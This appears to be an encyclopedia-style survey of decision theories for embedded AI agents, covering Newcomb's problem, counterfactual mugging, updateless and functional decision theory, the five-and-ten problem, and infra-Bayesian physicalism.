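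A causal agent may even pay to become an agent that takes one box. Everitt and colleagues let the agent buy a contract for \$300,000 that requires it to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes taking one box the better action, so a predictor who knows about the contract will expect the agent to take one box. With a 99 per cent predictor, the agent nets about \$690,000 with the contract and \$11,000 without it. A causal agent therefore buys the contract only if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it has no use for the contract. The designer could have obtained the same benefit without spending the \$300,000 by installing a program that takes one box.

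### Choosing over many steps

Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Such an agent has a model of the environment and its own future actions, which it may not be able to predict with certainty. It cares about the total utility of its percepts over a fixed lifetime, and it must choose a policy it will still want to follow at every later step. In simplified notation, the value of a policy $\pi$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is

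$$V(\pi, ha) = \sum_e P(e)\,\big[u(e) + V(\pi, hae)\big]$$

The theories differ in how they calculate the probability $P(e)$ of the next percept. All three count past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

| Theory | Additional evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Sequential causal | None |
| Sequential action-evidential | The action the agent is about to take |
| Sequential policy-evidential | That action and everything the policy would do later |

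The two evidential versions can disagree. In a longer version of the kitten problem, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and the agent may later meet a kitten. According to Everitt and colleagues, the policy-evidential agent first considers that it would not pet a kitten, which makes it think it is probably healthy, so the doctor seems poor value. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only if it meets a kitten, and it prefers to see the doctor first.

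Everitt and colleagues' theory excludes policies that the agent would not keep to. This answers an objection to conditioning on a whole policy, which is that an agent that dislikes rain could make its policy evidence for dry weather by planning some wildly improbable action for rainy days. Everitt and colleagues reply that the agent would usually have no reason to carry out the plan if it did rain.

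Everitt and colleagues prove that, for causal agents, choosing a policy and choosing an action give the same predictions. They set a policy by fixing each of the agent's future actions, one after another, and leaving the hidden state alone. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state contains the prediction, so the contents of the box stay the same and taking both boxes is still better by \$1,000. Setting a policy can instead mean installing a program that the predictor will read, which changes the code as well as the actions and so can change the contents of the box. For the whole-environment criterion, supposing that the agent has a given policy must mean supposing that the machine contains a particular program, because an embedded predictor can respond to the program before the agent acts.

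### Deciding before the evidence arrives

A program can observe things its designer could not have known when she installed it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million dollars should take both boxes under both theories, because \$1,001,000 is more than \$1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so such agents usually find the second box empty and average \$11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent that could commit beforehand to leaving the \$1,000 when the second box is full would average \$990,010.

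The predictor in this version has to forecast how the program would respond to one particular observation. If it just forecast what the agent will do, a program could make every forecast wrong by taking one box only when the million was absent. A predictor that reads the program avoids this circularity because it can work out the response to a full box before deciding whether to fill it.

Everitt and colleagues describe a related oddity that arises when the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agent avoids looking, because it predicts that it would take both boxes once it saw what was inside. The causal agent is indifferent to looking. The designer's best program has no reason to avoid looking, since it can look and still take one box.

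Counterfactual mugging separates the designer from the agent more sharply. *Timeline of decision theory* credits it to Vladimir Nesov, who published it in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose that the agent starts with \$100, the predictor is perfect and the coin lands heads. Paying then leaves the agent with nothing, since it could collect the \$10,000 only on tails.

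Before the toss, a program that pays is worth 0.5 × \$0 + 0.5 × \$10,100 = \$5,050, and a program that refuses is worth \$100. Paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, points out that causal and evidential agents both refuse when the predictor asks for the money, although both would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

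According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent must change its reasoning in two ways to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. It must choose a policy instead of an action, and it must compare policies without conditioning on what it has observed. The first change is not enough by itself, because an agent that compares policies while assuming that the box is full will still take both boxes.

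Copies of the agent raise a further question about what the intervention reaches. Suppose that two machines running the same code play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier for embedded Bayesian agents. If a factory loads one file onto both machines, changing the file changes both, and a program that cooperates is worth 3 against 1 for one that defects. If the designer changes only one machine and the other keeps its code, defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other machine does. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI, always supposes that every copy changes together. MacDermott and colleagues compare the resulting recommendations:

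| How the agent evaluates its options | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action (evidential) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the action (causal) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Condition on the policy, ignoring observations | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the policy of one machine, ignoring observations | One box | One box | Defect |
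| Intervene on the policy of every copy, ignoring observations (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An intervention on every copy may be one that nobody could carry out. A factory can change a file, but nobody can run an experiment in which the same source code compiles differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional decision theory still doesn't explain how an agent could, even in principle, find out what it needs to know. Conditioning on the policy requires only ordinary probabilities and gives the same answers in all three problems, so they think it is probably an adequate substitute.

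### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009, in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm $S$, which receives a string $X$ of all its memories and sensory data and returns an output $Y$. In his setup, the universe is a program that calls $S$. Choosing $Y$ determines what happens wherever the universe runs $S$ on $X$, including inside a predictor that simulates $S$. If the agent isn't sure which program the universe is, it considers a list of candidates and picks the output with the highest expected utility across them.

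The algorithm never rules out a candidate universe because of what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, it keeps counting both the universe where the coin lands heads and the one where it lands tails, and it pays the \$100. It can still learn in the ordinary way, because its policy can map different inputs to different outputs. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. Given a record of earlier draws, the best probability to give for red is the fraction of red balls left in the urn, which is also the result of Bayesian updating.

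In this first version the algorithm chooses a separate output for each input, which can prevent copies from coordinating. Suppose that two copies receive different numbers and earn a reward only if one says "left" and the other says "right". Neither copy can settle on an answer without knowing what the other will do. Dai later had the algorithm choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping $f$ as

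$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

where $E$ is a possible history of the candidate universes, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability that the agent's mathematical judgement gives to $E$ if the agent implements $f$. The algorithm finds the best mapping $f^*$ before it looks at any input. It then returns $f^*(X)$ when $X$ arrives.

This is close to what the designer does under the whole-environment criterion, and some writers have described the theory in terms of a designer. *Simplificational Causal Decision Theory* (2020) describes an earlier theory in which a "Master Programmer" supplies the program with the highest utility averaged over possible worlds. The earlier theory's inventor later decided that it was basically an improved version of Dai's theory. A commenter on Dai's post proposed the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which another commenter called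 "pass the buck" decision theory. Under this rule, the algorithm returns the entry for $X$ in the table its creator would have written, given unlimited time to find the best output for every input.

Unlike the whole-environment criterion, McAllister's formula ranks mappings instead of programs, so it ignores the heat a program produces and the memory it uses. The updateless agent also has to find the best mapping itself. For this, Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates the results of computations the agent has not carried out. He described how to handle such uncertainty as an open problem. The whole-environment criterion does not require the program to contain such a subroutine, but a designer applying the criterion has the same difficulty.

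### Whose starting beliefs the agent should keep

Updateless agents do well on average over the worlds they consider possible at the start. A designer who knows more than the agent did at the start may not want it to maximize this average. If she installs the program after seeing the coin land heads, a program that pays the \$100 loses her \$100. An updateless agent with a universal prior pays anyway, to benefit a world that she knows does not exist. If the predictor returned every day to ask for another \$100 because of the same toss, the agent would keep paying until its money ran out.

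The whole-environment criterion separates what the designer has already observed from what the program will observe. Orseau and Ring want $\rho$ to include all the relevant knowledge that people have, so the best program can take account of the former and still be updateless about the latter. Suppose that the designer installs the program after the toss, that she thinks the coin landed heads with probability $h$, and that the predictor will read the program's code. A program that pays is worth $(1-h) \times \$10{,}100$ and one that refuses is worth \$100. Paying is better unless she is more than about 99 per cent sure of heads.

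A designer can't write everything she knows into a program, though, so an agent may have to learn for some time before it knows as much. If it fixes its policy before then, it may commit itself permanently because of beliefs it would soon have corrected. But if it keeps updating and expects to meet predictors, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops updating, which is an argument for making it updateless from the start. The designer could instead prevent the agent from rewriting itself until it has learned enough, or make it cautious about changing its own code. Neither solution guarantees that the agent will stop updating at the right time.

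*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests dating the agent's commitments from about the time it came into existence, once it knows the basic facts about our universe. The agent could in theory make all those commitments immediately, but in practice no agent can think through every possible bargain that early, so it has to work out later which commitments it would have wanted to make. On this view, the theory is partly a response to limited computing power.

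*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that no rule independent of the agents' beliefs can tell them when to let their choices depend on what others do. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that work badly together. Learning about each other might have removed the disagreement, but both agents fixed their policies before doing so.

### When an agent can prove what it will do

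All these theories require working out what would happen if the agent chose an option that it may not choose. For an agent that can reason about its own code, the question of what would happen can be meaningless. The five-and-ten problem is the simplest example. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will take the five, taking the ten has probability zero, so calculating what to expect given that it takes the ten requires dividing zero by zero.

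Logic alone can produce a worse result. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. The environment is a short program that gives the agent whatever it takes, and the agent knows both programs. We would expect the agent to find no proof that favours the five, and so to take the ten by default.

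If the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0" has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the five. The first half of the sentence is then true because the agent gets 5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. The agent's own theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem the theory then proves the sentence. An agent that searches for long enough therefore takes the five.

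More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that has no default action and takes whichever bill looks better according to the first proofs it finds. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

The designer does not face this problem directly, because she compares different programs and doesn't have to suppose that any of them does something it doesn't do. A program that always takes the ten is worth 10, and the proof-searching agent, given enough time, is worth 5. But the designer is also part of the environment, so if she could prove which program she was going to install, she would face the same difficulty in evaluating the alternatives.

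Everitt and colleagues avoid division by zero by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability. The reflective version of the universal distribution already has this property, and Wyeth observes that an agent using it could read its own source code without dividing by zero. He leaves open what would happen if some actions had probabilities very close to zero.

A small probability can still mislead the agent, as in Sink or Swim. Suppose the agent expects to take the ten only when its hardware fails, and such a failure usually destroys the bill. It then takes the five and never learns that taking the ten deliberately would have paid \$10. Intervening on the action would avoid this mistake because it leaves the chance of a failure unchanged. However, a causal diagram doesn't define what it means to change the output of a fixed program when we can prove what that program outputs.

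### Inserting other agents and allowing for the worst

Asymptotic decision theory, which builds on logical induction, tries to restore the missing comparison by treating an environment as a function that takes an agent as input and returns the result of putting that agent in the environment. The function is defined for every agent, so inserting a different one creates no contradiction. The real agent looks for functions that match the real world when the real agent is the input, then acts like the agent that does best in one of them.

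In the five-and-ten problem, one function might return the amount the inserted agent takes. Another might return 5 for agents that take the five and 0 for agents that take the ten. If the real agent takes the five, both functions match the result, so it can't show which is right. An agent that acts on the function that predicts the higher payoff takes the ten and gets \$10, where the second function predicted 0. A third function that predicted \$20 for taking the ten would also fail to match once the agent relied on it, because the agent would get only \$10.

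The guarantees hold only in the long run, and they assume that an agent's result depends smoothly on its behaviour, so that agents that act almost alike do almost equally well. This assumption can fail in environments that respond to an agent's code or heat, which the whole-environment criterion was meant to cover. The theory does not prove that a function that matches the real agent is right about other agents, or explain where a good collection of functions comes from.

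In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. If pressing the left button pays \$1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and pressing the right button pays \$1 with probability 0.5, the agent presses the right one. Such a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent too small to model everything.

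Physicalism adds joint hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations, along with a rule for working out which computations the physical world is running. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only outcomes in which its program, wherever it runs, does what that policy prescribes. If Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the program, supposing that the agent takes one box means supposing that the copy does too. Taking one box is then worth \$1,000,000, and taking both is worth \$1,000. The agent doesn't need a probability for its own action, so it never has to condition on an action with probability zero.

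Kosoy's theory also doesn't allow an agent to prefer that a computation not run at all, though the agent can prefer that it run and give a certain result. If experiences are computations, this excludes some ordinary goals, such as preventing an experience. The 2021 proposal didn't include a general proof that such an agent would learn to do well in a world that contains it, or a bound on how long the learning would take.

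Wyeth compares infra-Bayesianism with updateless decision theory as ways to handle limited computation. Updateless theories try to assign probabilities to the results of computations the agent has not finished. He expects a proper version to be hard to find because it would have to go through much of computational complexity theory. He finds infra-Bayesianism more promising because its proponents look for algorithms with provably good properties. But a superintelligent system could invent better algorithms than theirs, so he suspects it will be hard to show that infra-Bayesianism describes such a system unless they built it themselves.
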